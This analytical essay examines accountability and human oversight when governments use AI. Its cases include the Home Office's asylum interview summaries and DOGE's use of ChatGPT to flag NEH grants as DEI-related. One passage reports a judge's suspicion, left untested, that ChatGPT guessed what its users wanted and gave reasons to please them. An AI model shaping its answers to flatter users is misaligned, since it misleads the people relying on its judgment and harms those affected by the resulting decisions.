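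The comparison works well when the people who chose a system knew its risks. A manager who has seen one summary in eleven fail in a pilot, and who then cuts the time for checking, is in much the same position as the driver. The comparison works less well when a manager chose carefully. Suppose she found that the software made fewer errors than the old procedure and cut waiting times by months. Her choice was reasonable, so she does not deserve blame for it, but some applicants will still be wrongly refused. The reply also does little for answerability, because the applicant asked why the authority disregarded a letter, and the manager can explain only why she bought the software.

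Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, blame gaps in responsibility on the design of institutions and their software. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility dissipates because people wrongly treat software as able to bear it. An example is a spokesman saying "the system rejected your application". They mainly argue that accountability depends on penalties people want to avoid, such as losing a job, a promotion or their freedom. A developer can make software respond to a penalty, but can just as easily delete that response. Taking a faulty model offline may protect the public, but they think it doesn't hold the model responsible, just as swatting a fly doesn't hold the fly responsible.

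Schmitz and Bryson also point out that governments already reassign responsibility routinely. Civil servants carry out policies they may disagree with and receive little personal blame as long as they follow the rules, while an elected politician answers in public. An agency can similarly make particular people responsible for what its software produces. Schmitz and Bryson insist that these people have real discretion and be able to verify the output, since otherwise the agency has merely chosen a scapegoat.

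They think officials can verify the output without understanding how the model works. For instance, if software lists the disputed points in two documents, a person can compare the list with the documents. This is a fair answer to the complaint that AI is too opaque for government, but checking for omissions takes a lot of work. To be sure a summary has left out nothing important, the official has to read the whole file, which removes much of the reason for having a summary.

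Munch and colleagues argue that a responsibility gap can have some value. They imagine a government choosing whether human officials or an AI system should decide who receives financial aid. Both are equally accurate, and both will sometimes deny people money they are owed. If humans decide, some of them will be responsible for wronging a claimant. They may be punished or feel guilty, and Munch and colleagues think that being responsible for the wrong also makes their lives worse in itself. To support this last claim, they ask the reader to imagine being a parent whose daughter has been in a fight. Even if nobody would ever find out who started it, the parent would hope, for her sake, that she didn't.

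They claim only that this relief is one reason in favour of a gap, and accept that other reasons may well outweigh it in most real cases. One reason against a gap is that the claimant loses the chance to learn who wronged her and why. Their argument is also about automated decisions and does not transfer easily to advice. An official who signs a refusal on a machine's advice knows less about what she signed, but she may still face a complaint and feel guilty about it, so she gets little of that relief.

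### Ministers have always relied on advisers

The most serious objection to this worry is that ministers have always relied on briefs that someone else filtered, and that human advisers have biases too. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) lists many such failings. Judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race. Decisions on US disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. Politicians who evaluate schools emphasise the information that confirms what they already believed. Groups often make a shared bias worse, and Coglianese and Lai cite the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, when President Kennedy and his advisers asked few questions about the risks. They do not claim that AI would have prevented it, but they think AI should be compared with actual officials.

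Software may do much better than people on some tasks. By one estimate, machine learning could have reduced the jailing of defendants awaiting trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime. A ministry that refused such a tool because of a possible responsibility gap would be keeping people in jail so that someone could be blamed for the decisions.

Coglianese and Lai also argue that algorithms may make government more accountable, because a machine-learning system works only if someone states its goal with mathematical precision. The argument is plausible for a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date, since anyone can read the goal and object to it, but much less so for a language model that summarises files. Developers train such a model to predict text and to give answers that people rate highly, and neither goal specifies what a licensing official needs to know.

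The objection is right that software did not create the knowledge problem. If the filter in the clinic example were replaced by a clerk who read all the responses and set aside the one about the bridge, the official and the minister would know just as little. But someone in the ministry would have read that response, whereas with the software it is possible that nobody did.

A parliamentary committee can summon the clerk and ask whether he noticed the bridge, why he thought it didn't matter, and whether anyone had told him to look for reasons to close the clinic. It can then compare his answers with his emails and his colleagues' accounts. A language model can also answer these questions, but its answer is new text, not testimony about a motive. The clerk can also lose his job, which gave him a reason to be careful.

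He might also have gone to the minister and told her about the bridge. Schmitz and Bryson value differences in officials' moral convictions because those differences lead some officials to question instructions or expose wrongdoing. They worry that widespread use of similar AI systems would reduce this variety. Ten clerks will miss different things, and one may notice what another overlooked. If a ministry runs every file through the same model, the same kind of omission can recur in all of them. Coglianese and Lai count uniformity as an advantage, which it is when the treatment is correct. They note that when it is wrong, an agency may find it easier to fix one algorithm than to retrain many people.

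Software is also much easier to test. The licensing authority could run the care-home file through its summarising tool 100 times, then move the inspector's second letter from page 130 to page 3 and run it another 100 times. If the summaries left out the letter 60 times in the first set and 5 times in the second, the authority would know the letter's position mattered and could look for other files with important evidence near the end. It could also change the applicant's name and see whether the summary became harsher. Nobody could do this with a clerk, who would remember the file. Schmitz and Bryson, following the philosopher Seth Lazar, think explanations of this type can be enough to make a procedure legitimate. Such explanations show what caused a result and how small changes affect it, without requiring anyone to understand the model's inner workings.

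Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, warns against confusing this with accountability. He argues that organisations have become better at reconstructing decisions and worse at identifying anyone who can answer for them. His examples are hypothetical, so they don't establish a general trend, but the distinction is sound. The applicant would learn from the test why her letter disappeared, but she would still not have an official who had considered the letter and could defend the refusal.

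The test also requires the same model, instructions and settings that produced the original summary. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the authority can test only the new one, which may include the letter every time.

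## Can officials catch what the machine gets wrong or leaves out?

The care-home official could have caught the omission by reading her file as far as the inspector's second letter. A rule that leaves the final decision to a human protects applicants only if officials notice such mistakes reasonably often. Psychologists studied this in aircraft cockpits long before ministries bought language models. They separate commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

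Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people missed both wrong advice and omissions in a flight simulation, described in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges that were always accurate, and some also had a computer that announced problems. When the computer missed a problem, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When it recommended a wrong action, about two-thirds followed it, although the gauges contradicted it.

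### Experiments on public decisions

The best-known experiments on government came much later. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a score predicting how well each teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that human experts had.

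The three studies had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, all civil servants. Participants did not follow advice from the algorithm significantly more often than advice from experts in any of the studies. The second study did find *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on a low score if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the score came from an algorithm or from experts.

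The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

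These results are only partly reassuring. People did not trust an algorithm more than an expert, but the results would have been the same if they had followed both without thinking. *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2022) found more deference, with people putting a great deal of trust in algorithmic risk scores even after learning that the algorithm did no better than ordinary members of the public.

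Some officials catch errors in real cases. In Allegheny County, a technical fault once caused the family screening tool to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records.

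People do not always use the facts they have. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had taken a course on using AI and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others. Since only half their cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably around twice as large. The doctors had every relevant fact on the page and a strong professional reason to get the answer right, though they were not licensing officials.

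An official who reads only a summary is less able to catch errors and omissions than the call screeners and the doctors, who could compare the machine's output with the facts of the case. The summary may be all that the official knows about the case.

### Rules that require a human

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot carry out the oversight the policies require, and that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without correcting them. In his view, the assurance that someone is watching makes it easier for an agency to adopt such an algorithm, and for the agency and its supplier to avoid blame when it fails.

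Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The Allegheny case suggests that his first claim does not hold for every system, but it does not weaken this proposal. An agency whose staff can catch errors should be able to show it by planting some and counting how many the staff find.

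Some designs help people catch more of a machine's mistakes. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think?*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than showing them the advice with an explanation did. Participants liked the more effective designs least, and people who enjoy hard thinking gained the most.

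Asking officials to make their own judgment before they see the system's output suits systems that give a score or a recommendation. A social worker can read a referral, write down her own estimate of the risk, and then look at the score. The method does not suit summaries, because an official would have to read a 50-page transcript to form her own view of it, and would then have little need for the summary.

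An interface can also push officials towards agreement. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends which cases immigration staff should deal with and what action to consider. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals for it, and *The Guardian* reported their contents in November 2024. Officials had to give a written explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted one. The Home Office replied that staff assess each recommendation individually.

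If officials have to explain their decisions only when they disagree with the software, a tired official with a long list of cases could save time by agreeing. An auditor could then read why officials disagreed, but when they agreed, she couldn't tell whether they had assessed the case carefully or just clicked to accept. Asking for a sentence of explanation either way would remove the incentive to agree, although officials might soon start pasting in the same sentence.

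### What the asylum pilots measured

The Home Office's two asylum tools provide the most detailed public evidence about officials working with a language model. The Home Office tested them in 2024, in different offices:

| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
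| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

In a press release of April 2025, quoted in the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, the British government promised a saving of "up to an hour per case". That is exactly the sum of the two tools' separate savings, but no group in the pilots had used both. The figures came from officials' own logs, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available rather than because they were typical.

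The figure critics quote most often is the 9% of summaries that specialists withdrew before officials could use them. Officials never saw those summaries, so the figure measures how often the model failed but not how often officials would have noticed.

The same screening limits the Home Office's finding that the tool neither improved nor harmed decisions. At most, the pilot showed that summaries do no obvious harm after a specialist has checked each one, and specialists do not check each one today.

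The finding would be weak even without this problem. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions using Calibre, the department's quality assurance system, and upheld a similar proportion in both groups. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the group commissioned and published in March 2026, took this to mean that a similar proportion of cases had reached the same outcome. That is probably a misreading. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, the report of Britain's borders inspector, explains that Calibre scores the errors in a decision:

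| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 20% minor errors |
| 2 | 20% or more minor errors |
| 3 | At least one significant error |
| 4 | At least one fail error, outcome probably correct |
| 5 | At least one fail error, and either the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding |

Only the first two scores count as satisfactory. A serious omission can count as a significant error, so Calibre could in principle catch a decision that ignored part of an interview. But the assessor would have to go back to the transcript to find the omission.

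The scores are also unreliable. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's analysis of the same period gave 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. When senior caseworkers checked the specialist assessors' work, only 38% of their checks on decisions gave a satisfactory score.

The summary pilot was also too small to detect anything but a large effect. Even if assessors had scored every logged case, a gap of up to about 11 percentage points between the two groups could have been due to chance, assuming about half of decisions are normally satisfactory. They scored only a sample, so chance could have produced an even larger gap.

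The other evidence came from officials' opinions. The Home Office received 26 usable survey responses about the summaries. It reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in them, which would be six people if the figure comes from that survey. Only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. None of the 11 officials interviewed believed a summary had influenced a decision, but an official who had missed a fact without knowing it, because the summary omitted it, would have given the same answer.

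### Reading everything or trusting the summary

According to the legal opinion from Open Rights Group, officials who read the whole transcript to check a summary lose the time the summary was meant to save. If they do not read it all, they are relying on the summary for at least part of the evidence. The lawyers suspected that officials do rely on it, since the tool would otherwise have little point.

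In the pilot, the tool saved officials 23 minutes, or 32% of the time that those without it spent reviewing a transcript. Officials without the tool therefore spent about 72 minutes, and those with it about 49. If reading the summary took five of those 49 minutes, officials with the tool spent 44 on the transcript, about three-fifths of the usual time. They must have read faster, reread less or skipped parts of the transcript, but the Home Office did not record which.

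The innocent explanations are plausible. In the pilot, officials described the summary as a refresher. In a survey of 252 decision-makers that Tuckett reports, 73% said that in their unit the same official often or always interviewed the claimant and decided the claim. An official who conducted the interview last week may need only a reminder, and she can check the summary against her own memory. She may notice that it leaves out a beating the claimant described.

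This protection weakens over time and disappears when the interviewer leaves. Between April 2024 and May 2025, the department lost decision-makers at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. A new official who takes over one of their cases has never heard the claimant speak, so they would benefit most from a summary but are least able to notice what it leaves out.

Norris was answering a question about faulty summaries when he gave his April 2026 assurance that officials must read all the evidence. The Home Office had also said that the summary did not remove the requirement to review the full transcript, in reply to a freedom of information request quoted in the legal opinion. But *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), said that caseworkers did not have to check the software's output against the original.

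Both statements could be correct, because a department can require its staff to read a transcript without requiring them to compare the summary with it line by line. But an official who reads the summary first and then skims the transcript may see what she expects to see. Norris said that month that the department also had no standard operating procedure for the search tool, although caseworkers had received training and all staff had completed a general course called "AI for all".

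The minister's answer also depends on whether anyone checks that officials do the reading. Norris pointed to quality checks in which assessors judge whether the official considered all documents "submitted in support of a claim". Read literally, that wording does not cover the interview transcript, which the Home Office produces itself, though assessors may interpret it more broadly. If a decision letter does not mention part of an interview, an assessor cannot easily tell whether the official read that part and thought it unimportant or never read it. Most decisions receive no such check, because the department's target for routine sampling is 2%.

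Officials are under pressure to work quickly. In the survey that Tuckett reports, 84% of decision-makers said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. After changing computer systems, the department could also no longer tell the units how their decisions had fared on appeal. An official who trusted a bad summary and refused a genuine refugee might therefore never learn of the mistake.

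The same findings support the Home Office to some extent. The quality of asylum decisions was poor before the summaries were introduced, and tired people also skip things when they read transcripts. In a separate exercise in August and September 2025, the department's own experts examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked sufficient evidence. A good summary might direct an official to a fact that she would otherwise have missed. To know whether summaries do this more often than they cause officials to miss facts, the department would have to compare decisions made with unscreened summaries against decisions made without any, and assess both against the full transcript.

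### What happened after the rollout

The policy search tool reached all decision-making units by July 2025, and the summarising tool began operating on 27 April 2026. Tuckett called the search tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". Some officials had also used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters without permission. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) draws on 17 interviews about AI in the British public sector, in which participants described similar unofficial use in local councils. Checks on the approved tools will not catch errors that come from this unofficial use.

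The department's own experts checked 203 of the summaries produced after the rollout. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed a first assessment, and that 30 of the 56 that went to a second assessment failed that too. Those 30 are 15% of the sample, still well above the pilot's 9%.

The figures are not directly comparable, because the definition of failure appears to have changed. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes a Home Office disclosure of September 2026 that describes the newer test. A summary fails if the experts consider it not useful for getting to know the case or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. The experts also score its relevance, including whether it left out the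 most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot make it fail.

The test has a serious flaw because a summary can pass while leaving out something important. A summary that accurately described a claimant's journey, family and religion but left out his arrest could be consistent with the transcript and still seem useful to someone getting to know the case. An expert might fail it as not useful, but the rule doesn't require this. The share of summaries with important omissions could therefore be higher than the failure rate.

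Officials could report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, and Illingworth found that it received seven reports in four months. The Home Office has not published the number of summaries it produced, but Open Rights Group's estimate for April to July implies about 70,000. If 15% were faulty, officials received roughly 10,000 faulty summaries. Even if the Home Office produced only a tenth as many, there were about 1,000 faulty summaries and seven reports. Some officials must have noticed a mistake, relied on the transcript instead and reported nothing, so the number of reports does not show how many errors officials missed. But the department cannot use the low number as evidence that officials are catching errors.

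The search tool now gets less scrutiny than it did in April, when Norris said that experts were continuing to test it and that the department logged every question officials put to it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to EIN. If someone decided to check the tool, an auditor could use the logs to rerun old questions.

It is also unclear whether the tools have made the system faster. Open Rights Group's analysis of Home Office data, reported by EIN, found that the monthly number of initial decisions after April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staff shortages or policy changes could explain both, so the figures do not show that the tools slowed decisions. But the promised saving of an hour per case has not appeared in the overall figures.

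The borders inspector may now look into the Home Office's asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for next year.

### Would links to the source help?

Some officials in the pilot said that they saved little time because the summaries lacked source references and they had to search the transcript for whatever a summary mentioned. The legal opinion assumed that the search tool had the same defect, but the Home Office reported that users found it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries.

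Links from the summaries to claimants' answers would make false statements easier to catch. If a summary says that a claimant left her country in 2021, the official can click, read the answer and see that she said 2012. But checking twenty statements at a minute each would use up 20 of the 23 minutes saved, so officials would probably check only those that looked important or odd.

Links would help much less with omissions, because a fact left out of the summary has no link. They could even make matters worse. An official could check every link in the care-home summary, confirm that all three safety breaches were real, and take this as a sign that the summary was complete, even though it omitted the letter.

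Software that links a summary to the passages supporting it can also mark the passages that support nothing in it, and these could be more useful to the official. If a summary drew on 15 pages of a 50-page transcript, the official could concentrate on the other 35. This would save less time than reading the 15, but the official would see what the software had left out.

The legal opinion from Open Rights Group suggests a different tool that would index the transcript instead of rewriting it. It might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 as mentioning torture, and the official would then read them in the claimant's own words. An index can miss a paragraph too, but it does not look like a substitute for the transcript, so an official is less likely to read only the index.

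The claimant is best able to spot an omission because she knows what she said. According to the legal opinion, she never sees the summary, although she or her lawyer can get the transcript and the recording. Showing her the summary before the decision would add the only check by someone who already knows what it should contain. This would take some time, and a claimant without a lawyer or good English might struggle to correct the summary.

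The department could also adapt the idea of judging first. In one case in twenty, chosen at random, the official would read the whole transcript and list the important facts before opening the summary. Officials would lose the 23-minute saving in those cases, which would add a little over a minute per case when averaged over all cases, plus the time to write the list. With 70,000 cases, the department would have 3,500 comparisons instead of 203, and they would measure omissions directly. Officials would also learn what kinds of facts the tool tends to leave out, which they cannot learn now.

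None of these measures fully resolves the dilemma, because officials can still be certain that nothing is missing only by reading everything. But the measures let the department find out how much is left out to save the 23 minutes, and decide whether that is acceptable. The acceptable rate of omissions is presumably very low for a claim that could end with someone being returned to torture.

### Agents are harder to check

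Almost all of this evidence concerns a person looking at a single output, such as a score, a diagnosis or a summary. It may not apply to agents. Rystrøm and colleagues class agents separately from other systems because agents affect accountability and other public values differently.

Suppose an agent prepares an asylum case in ten steps. It searches for country reports, decides which ones to open, extracts passages, compares them with the interview and drafts a letter. If each step is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, all ten will be right in only 82% of cases. The official sees the letter at the end. If the agent opened an outdated report at the second step, every later step may be accurate and well referenced, and the official will not find the mistake by comparing the letter with its sources.

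The official could approve each step instead. But with thirty files she would have 300 approvals, most of them for steps that were fine, and she would probably start approving them without checking. An agent may also act before she looks. If it has already written to the claimant asking for a document within 14 days, correcting the file does not withdraw the letter.

Agents could be easier to oversee in one respect. A summary doesn't show what the model passed over, but an agent can keep a log of its searches and of the documents it opened and ignored. A second program could go through that log and point the official to the two or three choices that mattered most. An agency could test whether officials catch more errors this way by planting an outdated report among the sources and counting how many officials notice it.

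## Who decided when ChatGPT screened US humanities grants?

An official who catches an error still needs the power to correct it. In April 2025 Michael McDonald was acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. He received a list of grants to cancel, with a short reason beside each. He did not know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons, but he objected that some of them did not justify cancelling the grants. Two men from another government body cancelled those grants anyway, in letters that carried his name.

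The cancellations covered more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholars and their associations sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* and won in the federal district court in Manhattan. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, dated 7 May 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of officials using a language model to make decisions.

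### From staff ratings to cancellation letters

Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to award grants, but the chairperson must normally wait for a recommendation from a council of private citizens. Expert panels and staff review proposals before the council does, and chairs have accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time. The NEH rarely cancelled grants. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of cancellations, both involving recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

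In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice or "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but did not cancel any at this stage.

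On 12 March, NEH's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body set up in the president's office that January to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties and had never before worked in government or awarded a grant. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The day after the meeting, Wolfson sent them the staff ratings.

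Fox then gave ChatGPT the short spreadsheet description of each grant that staff had rated not applicable and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The model had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

The words "at all" made it very easy for ChatGPT to answer yes, since most work in the humanities relates to some group's history or culture. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also answered yes for a project to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion.

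McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what the two men wanted and supplied reasons to please them. Parikh's experiments on sycophantic agreement make this plausible, but nobody tested it here, and ChatGPT did answer no for some projects. The wording of the question may explain the answers on its own. Anyone with the spreadsheet could test this by asking ChatGPT whether each project was *mainly* about DEI and counting how many answers changed.

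Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings and sent the lists to McDonald. McDonald therefore saw a reason beside each grant but not where it had come from. On 31 March Fox told McDonald in writing that "we're getting pressure from the top" and that Fox and Cavanaugh would prefer him to stay on their side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was meant to hurry McDonald.

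McDonald replied the next day. He asked them to spare any grant whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the recommendation. Fox sent the letters in the first days of April from an email address outside NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

One version of the letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. It said that NEH was redirecting its money to the president's agenda and that the recipients' grants did not comply with the agreed terms, though DOGE had not checked whether they did. It gave McDonald's address for urgent questions, but he could not have explained why one grant was on the list and another was not.

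ChatGPT may have changed the fate of fewer grants than this account suggests. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel, and McMahon found that it cancelled 1,057 of them because a person or software had labelled them DEI. The other 420 or so were listed without that label, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, so a grant without the label still had less than a one in ten chance of surviving. The two men wanted to cancel nearly everything, and ChatGPT gave them a written reason for doing so.

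### The defence that the chairman decided

The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he "was the final decider". The government needed this to be true because Congress had given DOGE no power over grants. In a separate case about whether the public could demand DOGE's records, the government had also told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

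McMahon thought the documents contradicted McDonald's testimony so clearly that the point did not need a trial. Fox and Cavanaugh had controlled the lists, turned down the chairman's requests, added grants at the last minute, and written and sent the letters. McDonald had written in an email that the decision was theirs. McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf".

McMahon also relied on McDonald's inability to explain the results. DOGE had kept a grant to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an online encyclopedia of Virginia but cancelled others that it associated with inclusiveness. When a lawyer asked McDonald why, he had no idea. In her view, someone who cannot explain such a difference "plainly is not one who exercises meaningful decisionmaking authority".

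This treats an official's ability to explain a decision as evidence of who made it. A court that relied on that evidence alone could wrongly conclude that officials had not made their own decisions. The care-home official could not fully explain her refusal either, yet nobody had overruled her. An official also doesn't lose control simply by following advice nearly always, as NEH's chairs had done with their council for years.

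A more reliable test of who decided is what happens when the official disagrees with the advice. An NEH chair who disagreed with the council could reject its recommendation. When McDonald disagreed with DOGE, the cancellation letters went out anyway. He had swapped roles with his advisers, who now made the decisions. Unlike the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, McDonald knew enough to object to some of the cancellations.

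McMahon called McDonald powerless, but he did make one decision, to let DOGE use his name. He could have refused and told the recipients, or Congress, who was cancelling the grants. Fox and Cavanaugh might well have cancelled them without him. But by Thompson's test, "I had no choice" excuses McDonald only for what he could not prevent, so it does not excuse him for letting DOGE use his name.

### The defence that ChatGPT did the classifying

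The government also suggested that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this to the excuse given by one of the comedian Flip Wilson's characters, that the devil made her do it. In the central passage, on pages 93 and 94, she wrote that ChatGPT "was the Government's chosen instrument" and that the law could not treat the two as separate actors.

McMahon reasoned that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not produce a single case in which Fox had disagreed with a yes from the model and kept the grant. Fox also defended the answers under oath, agreeing, for instance, that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI". McMahon added that lawyers who file briefs containing citations invented by AI cannot escape punishment by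 blaming the software.

Later in the opinion she wrote more generally that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications as part of its official actions, they "are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". This rules out what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, at least in her court, because an agency cannot reduce its responsibility by handing the sorting to a machine. Failing to check the output does not help the agency either, and in this case it made the agency's position worse.

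The rule makes the government responsible as a body, which is less than Thompson asks for. The recipients sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official capacities, and McMahon awarded no damages, so her judgment held no individual personally liable.

Her reasoning also works better when a tool supplies a label than when it leaves something out. Fox could read the word "yes" and act on it, so it makes sense to say he adopted it. The care-home official never learned that the summary had left out a letter, so it would be odd to say she adopted the view that the letter didn't matter. A court could still hold the licensing authority responsible for using the tool, but it would need a different argument.

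### Three separate holdings

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds, and ChatGPT's part in each was different.

The First Amendment forbids officials to withdraw NEH grants because they dislike a project's viewpoint. The government may promote its own opinions, but these grants pay for other people's work. McMahon found that DOGE had broken this rule by singling out projects it associated with DEI. She also found that it had penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration, which she treated as discrimination based on perceived political ties.

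This holding did not depend on whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate. DOGE had acted on what it believed the projects expressed, which was unlawful whether the belief was right or wrong. A perfect classifier would have spared the Roman laws and Boston Pops projects, but canceling grants only for real DEI projects would have violated the First Amendment just as clearly.

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection allows the federal government to sort people by race only when it has a compelling reason and does so as narrowly as possible. Similar rules, some less strict, cover religion, national origin, sex and, in the New York federal courts, sexual orientation. McMahon found that DOGE had used all these traits, including race, as grounds for cancelling grants, and that its reasons would have failed even the most lenient test.

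ChatGPT gave opposite answers for two projects about veterans. It answered yes for a series of discussions on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, because the series would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature, because that one "focuses on veterans". DOGE marked only the first for termination.

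ChatGPT mattered most to this holding because its answers put the discrimination in writing. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases the rationale showed ChatGPT had answered yes solely because a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. That inference is a little too quick, since a model's explanations of its own answers are unreliable, but her conclusion does not depend on it, because Fox used the explanations as his own reasons and stood by them. One project was a film about the Colfax massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana after the Civil War. Asked why it counted as DEI, Fox replied that it was "focused on a singular race".

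**Lack of statutory authority.** Congress had given the power over grants to NEH's chairperson. McMahon held that the president could not move it to DOGE by executive order, and noted that he had not tried to. His orders instructed agency heads to review grants "in consultation with" DOGE staff, whose job was to advise.

Fox and Cavanaugh lost on this point because they took over a power that belonged to someone else, and they would have lost even if they had read every application in full and written each reason by hand. They might have won on it if they had used ChatGPT to draft a list that McDonald was free to change. The holding does not stop an authorised official from using a language model.

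McMahon did not decide the recipients' fourth claim, that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law under which American courts review federal agencies' decisions. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it doubtful that her court could hear the claim, and the recipients had already won everything the claim could have given them. It was the claim that most directly raised the question of whether a one-line answer based on a brief description is an adequate reason for cancelling a grant. She was scathing about the method in her opinion but did not rule on that question.

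### How the facts came out

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. None showed how the grants were chosen or mentioned keyword searches or AI. In July 2025, with little more than this to go on, McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations on free-speech grounds, but she thought the recipients had not shown that they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. Ten months later, with the evidence she had lacked, she ruled for them on that claim.

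Getting this evidence took a long fight over discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. McMahon ordered the government in December 2025 to produce DOGE's records and let lawyers question its staff, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which summarizes one of the two lawsuits she heard together. In January 2026, nine months after the letters went out, the government handed over about 3,700 documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. It withheld another 96 until McMahon rejected all its grounds for doing so.

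Some of the evidence no longer exists. The plaintiffs complained that McDonald had set the messaging app Signal to delete his messages after "a matter of days", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, which covers the companion lawsuit. McMahon criticised the government's record-keeping but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of court.

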